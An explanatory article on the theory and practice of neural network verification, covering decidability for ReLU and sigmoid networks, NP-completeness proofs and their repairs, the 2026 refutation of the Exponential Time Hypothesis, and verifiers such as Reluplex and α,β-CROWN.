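# Neural network verification: from undecidability to computational intractability

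## Why properties of a fixed network can be decided

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a trained neural network meets a stated requirement on every input in some set. The set usually contains infinitely many inputs, so running the network on examples can reveal a violation but can't rule one out. In an early success, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved several properties of prototype networks for a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, for example that they never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close enough and on a collision course.

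An algorithm can decide in finite time whether a neural network with fixed weights behaves safely, if the network is built from ReLUs, a very common kind of unit. Two classical theorems show that no algorithm can decide this for every possible program, but a network with fixed weights is a much narrower object than a program. However, all known exact methods can take time exponential in the size of the network.

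### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A yes-or-no problem is decidable if one algorithm answers every instance correctly in finite time. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program eventually stops when started on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this problem is undecidable. Suppose a program H always returned the right answer. H could then be used to build a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program halts when run on its own text. If H returns "halts", D loops forever, and if H returns "runs forever", D stops. When D is run on its own text, it therefore stops if H returned "runs forever" and loops if H returned "halts". H is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

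In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended this to every property of a program's input-output behavior that some programs have and others lack, such as "never outputs a negative number". Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide any such property for all programs.

Both theorems rule out a single algorithm that works for every program. Programmers can still prove things about a particular program, and often do. For a single program and input, the halting question is trivially decidable, because either the algorithm that always prints "yes" or the one that always prints "no" is correct, even if nobody knows which. Only a question about an infinite family of cases can be undecidable, so the question about neural networks must cover a family too. Is there one algorithm that takes any network of a certain kind and any property of a certain kind, and always returns the right answer?

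### Why halting is not enough

The properties of a fixed ReLU network are decidable. The network runs through a fixed number of layers and stops, so the halting problem does not arise, but that alone does not prove decidability.

Let M be any program with its input fixed, and for t = 0, 1, 2, … let f(t) be 1 if M halts within t steps and 0 otherwise. We can always compute f(t) by simulating M for t steps. But f(t) = 0 for every t exactly when M never halts, so an algorithm that could decide this for every M would solve the halting problem. No such algorithm exists, even though each f can be computed by a program that always halts.

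The difficulty is that t has infinitely many values and nothing in general connects them, so checking every t up to a billion doesn't settle the case of a billion and one. A ReLU network on real-valued inputs also has infinitely many possible inputs, so halting on each one is not enough to make its properties decidable. They are decidable because the network's function consists of finitely many linear pieces.

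### Networks, specifications and queries

A feedforward network is a network whose input passes once through a fixed number of layers, with no loop. Write v₀ for the list of input numbers. Hidden layer i takes the previous list and computes

zᵢ = Wᵢ vᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ, then vᵢ = ReLU(zᵢ).

Here Wᵢ is a table of weights and bᵢ is a list of constants (the biases). Training sets both, and afterwards they stay fixed. ReLU is the function max(0, x), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network applies it to each entry of zᵢ separately. The output layer also computes a weighted sum plus a bias, but without a ReLU. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) requires all weights and biases to be rational numbers. This is not a limitation in practice, because every finite floating-point number is rational.

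The specification is the formal statement of which inputs are allowed and what the outputs must satisfy. Its basic form is a list of linear inequalities, some on the inputs and some on the outputs. A verification query is the question of whether any allowed input makes a given network produce a forbidden output. The answer is "yes" if such an input, called a counterexample, exists, and "no" if the property holds for every allowed input.

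Suppose a network classifies handwritten digits by scoring each possible digit, and it must still label a certain image as a 7 when no pixel changes by more than 0.01. Two inequalities per pixel describe the allowed inputs. An output is forbidden if any other digit scores at least as high as the digit 7, so verification takes nine queries, one for each other digit. Specifications that contain "or" can be split into separate queries in this way, so the "or" does not affect decidability.

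The decidability result covers only properties that someone has managed to write down formally, which is hard when a property depends on what an input means. Sälzer and Lange give the example of an X-ray classifier and the property that a picture shows a bone with a hairline fracture. Nobody knows how to write that property as simple inequalities over pixels.

### Checking every activation pattern

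For any given input, each ReLU is either active (passing its value on) or inactive (outputting zero). An activation pattern records which ReLUs are active. A network with n ReLUs has at most 2^n patterns, and often far fewer can occur.

Once a pattern is fixed, each ReLU reduces to a linear equation and a linear inequality. If a ReLU with incoming value z is active, its output is z and z ≥ 0. If it is inactive, its output is 0 and z ≤ 0. (The two cases agree at z = 0, so the overlap is harmless.) Working forward through the layers, one can write every value in the network, including the outputs, as a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The query then becomes a list of linear inequalities in the inputs, some from the specification and the rest from the sign conditions on the ReLUs. Linear programming can decide whether such a list has a solution.

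Whether a linear program has a solution is decidable, even though its variables range over all real numbers. The oldest method, Fourier–Motzkin elimination, removes the variables one at a time. Each inequality that contains a variable x gives either a lower bound or an upper bound on x in terms of the other variables, and a suitable x exists exactly when no lower bound exceeds an upper bound. The inequalities containing x can therefore be replaced by comparisons of each lower bound with each upper bound, which don't contain x. Once every variable has been removed, only comparisons between numbers remain, such as 0 ≤ 1, and the program has a solution exactly when they are all true. Practical solvers use faster methods, and some algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time.

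The decision procedure solves one linear program for each pattern. Every allowed input follows at least one pattern, so if a counterexample exists, some linear program has a solution, and that solution is a counterexample. If none has a solution, the property holds. The procedure stops after at most 2^n linear programs.

Two ReLUs are enough to show it at work. Take the network

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

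with x allowed anywhere in [0, 1], and make y > 1 the forbidden output. The function is just y = x in disguise, and Katz and colleagues use the same small network as their running example. The procedure does not need to know this.

| ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | What the pattern requires | Output | Largest y for x in [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | x ≥ 0 | y = x | 1 |
| active | active | x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0, so x = 0 | y = 2x | 0 |
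| inactive | active | x ≤ 0 | y = x | 0 |
| inactive | inactive | x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0, so x = 0 | y = 0 | 0 |

No pattern allows y > 1, so four small calculations have ruled it out for every real x between 0 and 1. In the row with both ReLUs active, the formula y = 2x would give 2 at x = 1, but the pattern's inequalities exclude that input. A procedure that ignored the inequalities would report a false alarm. If the forbidden output were y > 1/2 instead, the row with ReLU(x) active and ReLU(−x) inactive would have solutions, such as x = 3/4, and anyone could confirm this counterexample by running the network on it.

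Sälzer and Lange carry out the argument for any activation function made of finitely many linear pieces, not just ReLU, which has two. With k pieces per unit, there are at most k^n cases. They also point out that the argument extends to convolutional networks, the standard design for images, whose extra layers consist of the same kind of units.

Checking every pattern is impractical. The aircraft networks have 300 ReLUs each, which gives 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, patterns. Real verifiers rule out most of these without checking them individually.

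### Smooth activations and the exponential function

The sigmoid, σ(x) = eˣ/(eˣ + 1), is a smooth curve with no linear pieces, so there is no finite list of patterns to check. In exact real arithmetic, decidability depends on a problem in logic. Alfred Tarski proved that one algorithm can decide whether any statement about the real numbers is true, provided the statement uses only addition, multiplication, order and the usual logical words. He then asked whether this still holds when the exponential function is added, and the question has been open since the 1950s.

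*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) connected Tarski's problem to neural networks. Replacing each y = σ(x) with (eˣ + 1)·y = eˣ translates a sigmoid network into Tarski's language, so an algorithm for Tarski's problem would also verify every sigmoid network. The same trick works for softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Often softmax can be removed instead. If it appears only at the output and the property is about which score is highest, removing it makes no difference, because softmax never changes the order of the scores. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use softmax inside their layers, where it can't be removed this way.

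Translating Tarski's problem back into networks is harder, because a network layer multiplies values only by constants, never by each other. Isac and colleagues get multiplication out of logarithms. For x between 0 and 1,

σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(x + 1) = ln x,

where tanh is another common smooth activation. Once ln is available, the product ab is the number whose logarithm is ln a + ln b. The term ln(x + 1) comes from a rarer activation, NLReLU, defined as ln(ReLU(x) + 1). The full equivalence is therefore a theorem about networks that may mix ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU, and the 2023 proof does not go through without NLReLU. For networks with sigmoids alone, what follows is that they are decidable if Tarski's question has a positive answer. With a single hidden layer they are decidable without any assumption, a result that Isac and colleagues credit to earlier work by Ivanov and colleagues.

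A positive answer looks likely. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that it follows from Schanuel's conjecture. Under this conjecture, if n numbers are linearly independent over the rationals, then at least n numbers among them and their exponentials are algebraically independent. Roughly, this rules out accidental equations between numbers and their exponentials. Such equations are a problem for an algorithm because computing more digits can never confirm that a number is exactly zero. Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026), in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, give a new proof under the same assumption. They also recall that decidability is equivalent to a weak form of the conjecture, so a positive answer to Tarski's question requires proving at least that weak form. Schanuel's conjecture is still open, and D'Aquino and Eterović (2026), in *Revisiting the conjectures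 of Shapiro and Schanuel*, treat it as an unproved assumption.

Whether sigmoid verification is decidable is equivalent to an open problem, so the answer is unknown. A proof that it is undecidable would refute Schanuel's conjecture. The problem becomes decidable if one accepts a small error in the output. On a bounded set of inputs, a sigmoid network's output changes at a bounded rate, so checking a fine enough finite grid of points is enough to decide the property up to the chosen tolerance.

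### Networks on real computers

Deployed networks store each number in a fixed number of bits, often 32 or fewer, instead of using exact real arithmetic, so only finitely many inputs exist. In principle, one can run the network on every allowed input and check the output. This decides every property of this kind for any activation function, including sigmoid and softmax, as long as the hardware gives the same result each time. Questions about f(t) also become decidable if t has to fit in 64 bits.

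Five 32-bit inputs have 2^160 combinations, about 10^48, which is far too many to check one by one. Also, a proof about the network in exact arithmetic does not automatically cover the deployed network, where rounding can push an output that should equal 1 slightly above 1.

### P, NP and co-NP

Decidability puts no limit on running time, so we need other terms to compare how long problems take to solve. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For a verification query, an activation pattern can serve as this evidence, since checking it takes one linear program. co-NP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have such evidence. The question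 "does the property hold for every allowed input?" is in co-NP because a counterexample shows that the answer is no.

A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one NP-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP. Finite precision does not remove this kind of hardness. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that verification is PSPACE-hard for networks with low-precision arithmetic and specifications about individual bits. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, a class that includes all of NP.

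Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it since the question arose in 1971 (Maier, 2026, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*). The nearest result came on November 23, 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP and VNP, two algebraic counterparts of these classes, are different. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls VP ≠ VNP a long-standing "warmup" for P ≠ NP.

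## Why the problem is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues stated in the 2017 Reluplex paper that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, and gave a proof in its appendix. Such a proof must show membership, meaning that the problem is in NP, and hardness, meaning that every problem in NP can be reduced to it. The theorem is true, but Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found and closed a gap in each part of the proof. The journal version by Katz and colleagues, published the same year, repairs the hardness proof in a slightly different way but does not close the gap in the membership proof.

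### Membership in NP

Katz and colleagues used a counterexample as evidence for a "yes" answer. Their method guesses an input, runs the network on it, and checks the output. But inputs are real numbers, and the proof didn't limit how many digits a counterexample might need. If the only counterexamples had 2^n digits, writing one down would take exponential time.

Sälzer and Lange guess the activation pattern instead. The pattern is short, with one bit per ReLU, and it is quick to check because the linear program that checks it grows only linearly with the size of the network and the specification.

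The repair also supplies the argument missing from the original proof, which guessed the input as evidence. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one whose length is polynomial in the length of the program. Sälzer and Lange conclude that every network with a counterexample has a reasonably short one, so guessing the input does work.

### From 3SAT to a network

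The hardness half starts from 3SAT, the standard NP-complete problem. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, all of which must be true. Each clause joins three items by "or", and each item is a variable or its negation. An example with four variables and three clauses is

(x₀ ∨ x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₀ ∨ x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃),

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Every problem in NP translates into 3SAT in polynomial time, so it is enough to translate 3SAT into verification queries.

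The network gets one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The negation of x is 1 − x. For a clause with items a, b and c, the expression

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

equals 1 if at least one item is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. Adding these up over all the clauses gives the number of true clauses.

The inputs can take any real value, and linear inequalities can't restrict them to just 0 and 1, because any linear inequality that holds at both values also holds everywhere between them. If every variable is 1/2, the three literals in each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause counts as true, even if the formula is unsatisfiable. The network itself therefore has to test whether its inputs are 0 or 1.

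Katz and colleagues used a small subnetwork (a "gadget") for this, which computes

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1)

for some small ε. The specification required the result to lie between 0 and ε, and the proof relied on this happening only when x is within ε of 0 or 1. Take ε = 0.1 and x = 0.2. The two ReLUs receive −0.1 and −0.7, so the result is 0 and the input passes. Sälzer and Lange point out that every x between 0 and 1 passes, for any positive ε up to 1/2. That includes x = 1/2, so the original construction would have answered "yes" for every formula, even one that no assignment satisfies.

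Their replacement is

ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2.

The two ReLUs together give the distance between x and 1/2, so the whole expression is 0 exactly when x is 0 or 1.

### A formula with 11 ReLUs

The full translation stacks these pieces in several layers, but Sälzer and Lange also found a version with a single hidden layer. For the formula above, it is

y = |x₀ − 1/2| + |x₁ − 1/2| + |x₂ − 1/2| + |x₃ − 1/2|
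  − ReLU(1 − x₀ − x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₀ − x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃).

Each absolute value stands for two ReLUs, as in the repaired gadget, so the network has 8 + 3 = 11 ReLUs. The three subtracted terms are penalties, one for each clause. In the second clause, for example, the items are 1 − x₀, x₁ and 1 − x₂, and 1 minus their sum is x₀ − x₁ + x₂ − 1. The specification allows each input to take any value in [0, 1], and the query is whether y can equal 2.

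| Input (x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) | Sum of distances | Sum of penalties | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.9, 1, 1, 0) | 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 |

The input (1, 1, 1, 0) makes all three clauses true, and y reaches 2. With all zeros, the first clause is false and incurs a penalty of 1. Setting every input to 1/2 avoids every penalty but reduces the distance to zero. Moving a single input from 1 to 0.9 is enough to keep y below 2.

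The same reasoning works for any formula with n variables and m clauses. The distances add up to at most n/2, reaching it only if every input is 0 or 1. The penalties are never negative, so y can equal n/2 only if they are all 0, which means every clause has a true item. Therefore, y can reach n/2 exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. The network has 2n + m ReLUs and is easy to write down, so the translation takes polynomial time.

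The resulting query resembles those engineers often ask about real networks. The allowed inputs form a box, as in the digit example, and since y never exceeds n/2, the question is whether one output can reach a threshold.

### Which networks are hard

One hidden layer and one output are therefore enough for NP-hardness. Using a separate construction with eight layers, Sälzer and Lange show that, for any positive rational numbers c and d, the problem is NP-hard even if every weight and bias is −c, 0 or d. It also stays hard if each ReLU has only one incoming connection with a nonzero weight, provided the network may also contain units that pass on a weighted sum unchanged.

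In *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024), Froese, Grillo and Skutella prove hardness using geometry. They consider whether a network with one hidden layer, one output and no biases can ever produce a positive output. Each hidden ReLU corresponds to a line segment from the origin. Adding up the segments of the ReLUs that contribute positively to the output gives a shape called a zonotope, and adding up those of the ReLUs that contribute negatively gives another. The output is positive for some input exactly when the positive zonotope is not contained in the negative one. Kulmburg and Althoff had shown in 2021 that deciding whether one zonotope contains another is co-NP-hard, so deciding whether the output can be positive is NP-hard.

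Approximating a network's maximum output within any multiplicative factor is also NP-hard, as Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. Such an approximation would still have to distinguish a maximum of 0 from a positive one, which is already NP-hard.

The exception is networks whose number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound k. They have at most 2^k patterns, and checking every pattern takes time polynomial in the size of the network. A network with no ReLUs needs only one linear program. Both results require fixed weights, but if the weights may vary within some tolerance, the query multiplies unknown weights by unknown values, and linear programming no longer applies. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), verification is then ∃R-complete, even without ReLUs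 and for arbitrarily tight tolerances. This means it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, which is at least as hard as every problem in NP.

### Finding a counterexample and proving there is none

Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Engineers usually hope that none exists, and the complementary problem of deciding whether the property holds for every allowed input is co-NP-complete. This is why some papers describe verification as NP-hard and others as co-NP-hard.

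A verifier that finds a violation can prove it by giving the counterexample. If the property holds, the obvious proof lists every activation pattern and shows that each one's linear program has no solution. The proof for each pattern can be short, because some weighted sum of the inequalities gives a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 1, but there may be exponentially many patterns. Verifiers can often rule out huge numbers of patterns with a single argument. However, if NP and co-NP differ, as most researchers believe, no proof system has a short, quickly checkable proof for every true property.

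The asymmetry is only in how easily an answer can be checked. Neither question is faster to decide than the other, because an algorithm that decides one also decides the other if we swap its "yes" and "no" answers.

### Worst cases and P versus NP

If P and NP differ, no algorithm solves every verification query in polynomial time. This does not determine how long any particular network takes to verify. The networks in the proof encode logic formulas using hand-set weights, and a trained network may be much easier. Katz and colleagues expected poor worst-case performance but still got usable results, because their search could ignore many of the ReLUs.

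*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) argues that the hard cases do not depend on exact weights, so a slight disturbance does not remove them. It uses smoothed analysis, which starts from a worst-case instance and then adds random noise. Because the starting point is a worst case, the analysis provides little evidence about trained networks.

P versus NP was still open on December 3, 2026, when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow discussed it in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP and doesn't expect a proof soon from people or machines. He also notes that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use, and that even if P ≠ NP, solvers could still work well on the problems people care about. So even with a proof that P ≠ NP, an engineer would not know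 whether a given network is feasible to verify.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-completeness also doesn't imply that verification takes exponential time. Even if P ≠ NP, the problem might be solvable in a time such as 2^√n, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than 2^n. For stronger lower bounds, researchers relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It states that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables.

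ETH is false. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a refutation in late October 2026, with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm solves 3SAT in time

2^O(n · log log n / √(log n)),

times a polynomial. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to contradict ETH. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had found the core of its algorithm on October 16 without human input. A simpler refutation followed within about a month, as Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports.

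Verification is NP-complete whether or not ETH holds, but the argument for a stronger conclusion from the same translation no longer works. The translation turns a formula with n variables and m clauses into a network with 2n + m ReLUs, and a standard lemma lets one assume that m is at most proportional to n. Under ETH, every exact verifier would therefore have needed time exponential in the number of ReLUs, and trying all the patterns would have been optimal up to a constant factor in the exponent. This conclusion may still be true, but it needs another proof.

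None of this produces a faster verifier. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, using the paper's own parameters, that the new algorithm does an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe has roughly 2^266 atoms, so no computer will ever store an input on which the algorithm helps. Someone may find a more practical variant, but Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that none will beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method behind today's practical 3SAT solvers.

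A fast 3SAT algorithm also wouldn't carry over directly to networks. The proof above turns formulas into networks, but using a 3SAT algorithm for verification requires turning networks into formulas. This is possible because verification is in NP, but the formula has to represent the network's arithmetic bit by bit. The aircraft networks have 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 weights. With just one variable per weight, the formula would have 2^13,000 assignments, compared with 2^300 activation patterns. OpenAI's algorithm can't offset this increase because it reduces the exponent only by a factor of about √(log n) / log log n, which, ignoring constants, is still close to 1 for a million variables. Computational Complexity describes the same obstacle for the traveling salesman problem, where the new algorithm gives no improvement because the translation into 3SAT adds too many variables.

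Gasarch suggests replacing ETH with the weaker hypothesis that, for some c between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3SAT in time 2^(n^c) (*3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!*, Computational Complexity, 2026). The new algorithms come nowhere near contradicting it. This hypothesis would still imply that verification takes much more than polynomial time. A 3SAT formula with n variables has at most about n³ different clauses, so the network has at most about n³ ReLUs. A verifier that took time 2^(N^a) on N ReLUs, with a < c/3, would then solve 3SAT faster than the hypothesis allows.

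### Few inputs or few layers

The hard networks with one hidden layer have many inputs, one for each variable of the formula. Some real networks have only a few inputs, such as the aircraft networks, which have five. This raises the question of whether having few inputs makes verification easy.

Verification is somewhat easier when a network has few inputs. Froese and colleagues consider networks with d inputs and h hidden layers, each with at most n ReLUs. Such a network has at most about n^(hd) linear pieces, and a verifier can check them all. For fixed h and d, the number of pieces is polynomial in n, but the exponent grows quickly as h and d increase. A network with five inputs and one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLUs can have up to about 10^15 pieces, and each further input multiplies this bound by 1,000.

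A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in d if some algorithm solves it in time f(d) times a power of the input's length, where f may grow very fast but the exponent does not depend on d. For networks with one hidden layer, deciding whether two different inputs ever give the same output is fixed-parameter tractable in d. At a 2025 conference, Froese and colleagues asked whether verification is too, and listed this as an open problem.

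Researchers have shown that verification is almost certainly not fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter is the number of inputs. They start from the problem of deciding whether a graph whose vertices have k colors contains k vertices, one of each color, that are all connected to each other. They translate this problem into verifying a network with one hidden layer, whose number of inputs grows only linearly with k. Because the graph problem is W[1]-hard, verification is too, which is strong evidence that neither is fixed-parameter tractable. With h hidden layers, verification is W[h]-hard, which places it at a higher level of the same hierarchy of presumably intractable problems.

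Deciding whether a network's output can be positive is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, if the number of inputs may grow. Restricting the number of inputs alone isn't enough for polynomial time either, because the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single input if the number of layers may grow.

These NP-hardness and W-hardness theorems still hold after the refutation of ETH, because the translations don't assume it. Concluding from W[1]-hardness that no fixed-parameter algorithm exists still requires assuming that W[1] contains problems that are not fixed-parameter tractable. ETH implied this, so its refutation removed one argument for the assumption, but nobody has refuted the assumption itself. Researchers still use it. *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT* (Siam, 2026) proves a new W[1]-hardness result for a problem about logic formulas two weeks after the refutation of ETH.

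Froese and colleagues also derived lower bounds on running time from ETH, which no longer supports them. They had concluded that verification with a fixed number of layers needs time n^Ω(d), so the exponent must grow in proportion to the number of inputs, and that checking all the linear pieces is therefore essentially optimal. Checking them all may still be optimal, since a false hypothesis can have true consequences, as Computational Complexity points out. Siam's paper suggests how such bounds might return in a weaker form. Instead of ETH, its own lower bound now assumes that no algorithm solves 3SAT with N variables in time 2^o(N/log N), which would be faster than the new algorithms.

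## How verifiers work and what they can prove

A verifier is sound if it reports a property as proved only when the property holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns yes or no. Checking every activation pattern is both sound and complete, but far too slow, so practical verifiers split the problem into cases only when necessary. Only experiments can show how often splitting is necessary on trained networks.

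### Reluplex

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex starts from values that may break some constraints and adjusts them a few at a time until every constraint holds or it shows that they can't all hold. It only handles linear constraints, so it can't deal with ReLUs directly.

Katz and colleagues give each ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output. Simplex treats them as separate numbers, so a ReLU can temporarily have input 0 and output 0.5. Reluplex later repairs such violations by changing one of the two values.

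Take the network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) again, and ask whether y can lie between 0.5 and 1 for some x in [0, 1]. Let b₁ and f₁ be the input and output of the first ReLU, and b₂ and f₂ those of the second.

| Step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with zeros | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise y to its lower limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Restore y = f₁ − f₂ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
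| Repair the first ReLU | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Restore b₁ = x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Restore b₂ = −x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Every constraint in the last row holds, including both ReLUs, so the answer is yes. The search finished without trying the active and inactive cases of either ReLU separately.

Repairs don't always succeed, because fixing one ReLU can break another. Once Reluplex has repaired the same ReLU five times, it splits the query into one case where that ReLU is active and one where it is inactive. It also keeps calculating limits on each variable. If these show that a ReLU's input is always positive, the ReLU is always active and needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that after Reluplex had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the limits determined whether each of the others was active or inactive.

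### The aircraft networks

The collision avoidance system, ACAS Xu, originally stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which 45 small networks could replace in under 3 megabytes. Each network receives the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

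Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, including these:

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 hours, without the timeouts |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
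| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Both proved for 42 networks | 8 hours and 3.5 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | Timed out on 1 network | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Counterexample for 1 network | 11 hours |

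The first property took about 37,000 splits per network, far fewer than the 2^300 patterns. The 35 counterexamples to the second property were harmless, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to the last property was a real error. It confirmed a disagreement with the original table that had already appeared in simulations, and Katz and colleagues planned to retrain the network.

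General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex. On eight easier queries with a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved them all and the commercial solver Gurobi solved three. Gurobi was fast on queries where it could avoid splitting into cases and timed out on the rest.

Marabou, first released in 2019, is a from-scratch rewrite of Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that, by default, adds up the violations of all the ReLUs and tries to reduce the total to zero, instead of repairing ReLUs one by one as before. This version also supports more than ten kinds of nonlinear function and can produce proofs that a separate program can check step by step.

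### Bounding the output

Reluplex looks for values that satisfy all the constraints at once. α,β-CROWN instead calculates bounds on the network's output. If every output within these bounds satisfies the specification, the property holds for every allowed input. α,β-CROWN won the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) in 2021, 2025 and 2026.

Consider

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

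for x in [−1, 1], with the property f ≤ 0.25. Obviously f is always 0, but a verifier sees two separate ReLUs. The simplest method calculates an interval for each. Both outputs lie between 0 and 1, so f is at most 1 − 0 = 1. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the intervals carry no information about the two ReLUs having the same input.

CROWN, the method at the core of α,β-CROWN, keeps this information by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. This is a relaxation, a simpler set of constraints that contains everything the network can do, and possibly more. If a ReLU's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

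αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. If z can't change sign, the ReLU is already linear and needs no relaxation.

In the example, l = −1 and u = 1. The first ReLU is at most (x + 1)/2 and the second is at least αx, so

f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − αx = 1/2 + (1/2 − α)x.

With α = 0 or α = 1, the right-hand side reaches 1 somewhere in [−1, 1], which is no better than the interval bound. With α = 1/2, the x cancels and the bound is 0.5.

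In a deeper network, CROWN starts at the output and works backward through the layers, replacing each ReLU with one of its two lines. It ends with a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The maximum of this sum over a box can be found without a linear programming solver, by setting each input to its upper limit if its weight is positive and to its lower limit if its weight is negative.

Every uncertain ReLU has its own slope α. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tunes these slopes by gradient steps, the same technique that trains networks. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so imperfect tuning makes the bound looser but never wrong. The tuning also improves l and u in the middle of the network, so the final bound can be tighter than one from a linear program that takes l and u as given.

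### Branch and bound

Even with the best slope, the bound in the example is 0.5, still above 0.25. The verifier now uses branch and bound, a search that splits a query into cases and discards each case that the bounds prove safe. Here it splits on the sign of x. If x ≥ 0, both ReLUs output x, and if x < 0, both output 0. The upper bound is 0 in both cases, so one split is enough to prove the property.

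A split is harder to use on a ReLU deep inside a network. The condition z ≥ 0 cuts the box of allowed inputs along a complicated boundary, but CROWN's last step takes the maximum or minimum over the whole box.

ReLU(x) on [−1, 1] shows the problem if the verifier can't shrink the interval after the split. In the active case, the ReLU equals x, whose minimum over the whole interval is −1. But the split requires x ≥ 0, so the true minimum in this case is 0.

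Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, bring the condition back with a multiplier β ≥ 0. Since x ≥ 0 in this case, subtracting βx can only make the value smaller. Any lower bound on

x − βx = (1 − β)x

is therefore also a lower bound on x. Over [−1, 1], the minimum of (1 − β)x is −1 for β = 0, −1/2 for β = 1/2, and 0 for β = 1. So β = 1 recovers the true minimum without a linear program. Each split ReLU gets its own β, and gradient steps tune these together with the slopes.

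Without the multipliers, bound propagation can fail to detect that a case contains no inputs. A verifier could then split every ReLU and still not reach an answer. Xu and colleagues used a linear programming solver in these situations to keep their method complete. Wang and colleagues report that β-CROWN was up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound based on linear programs.

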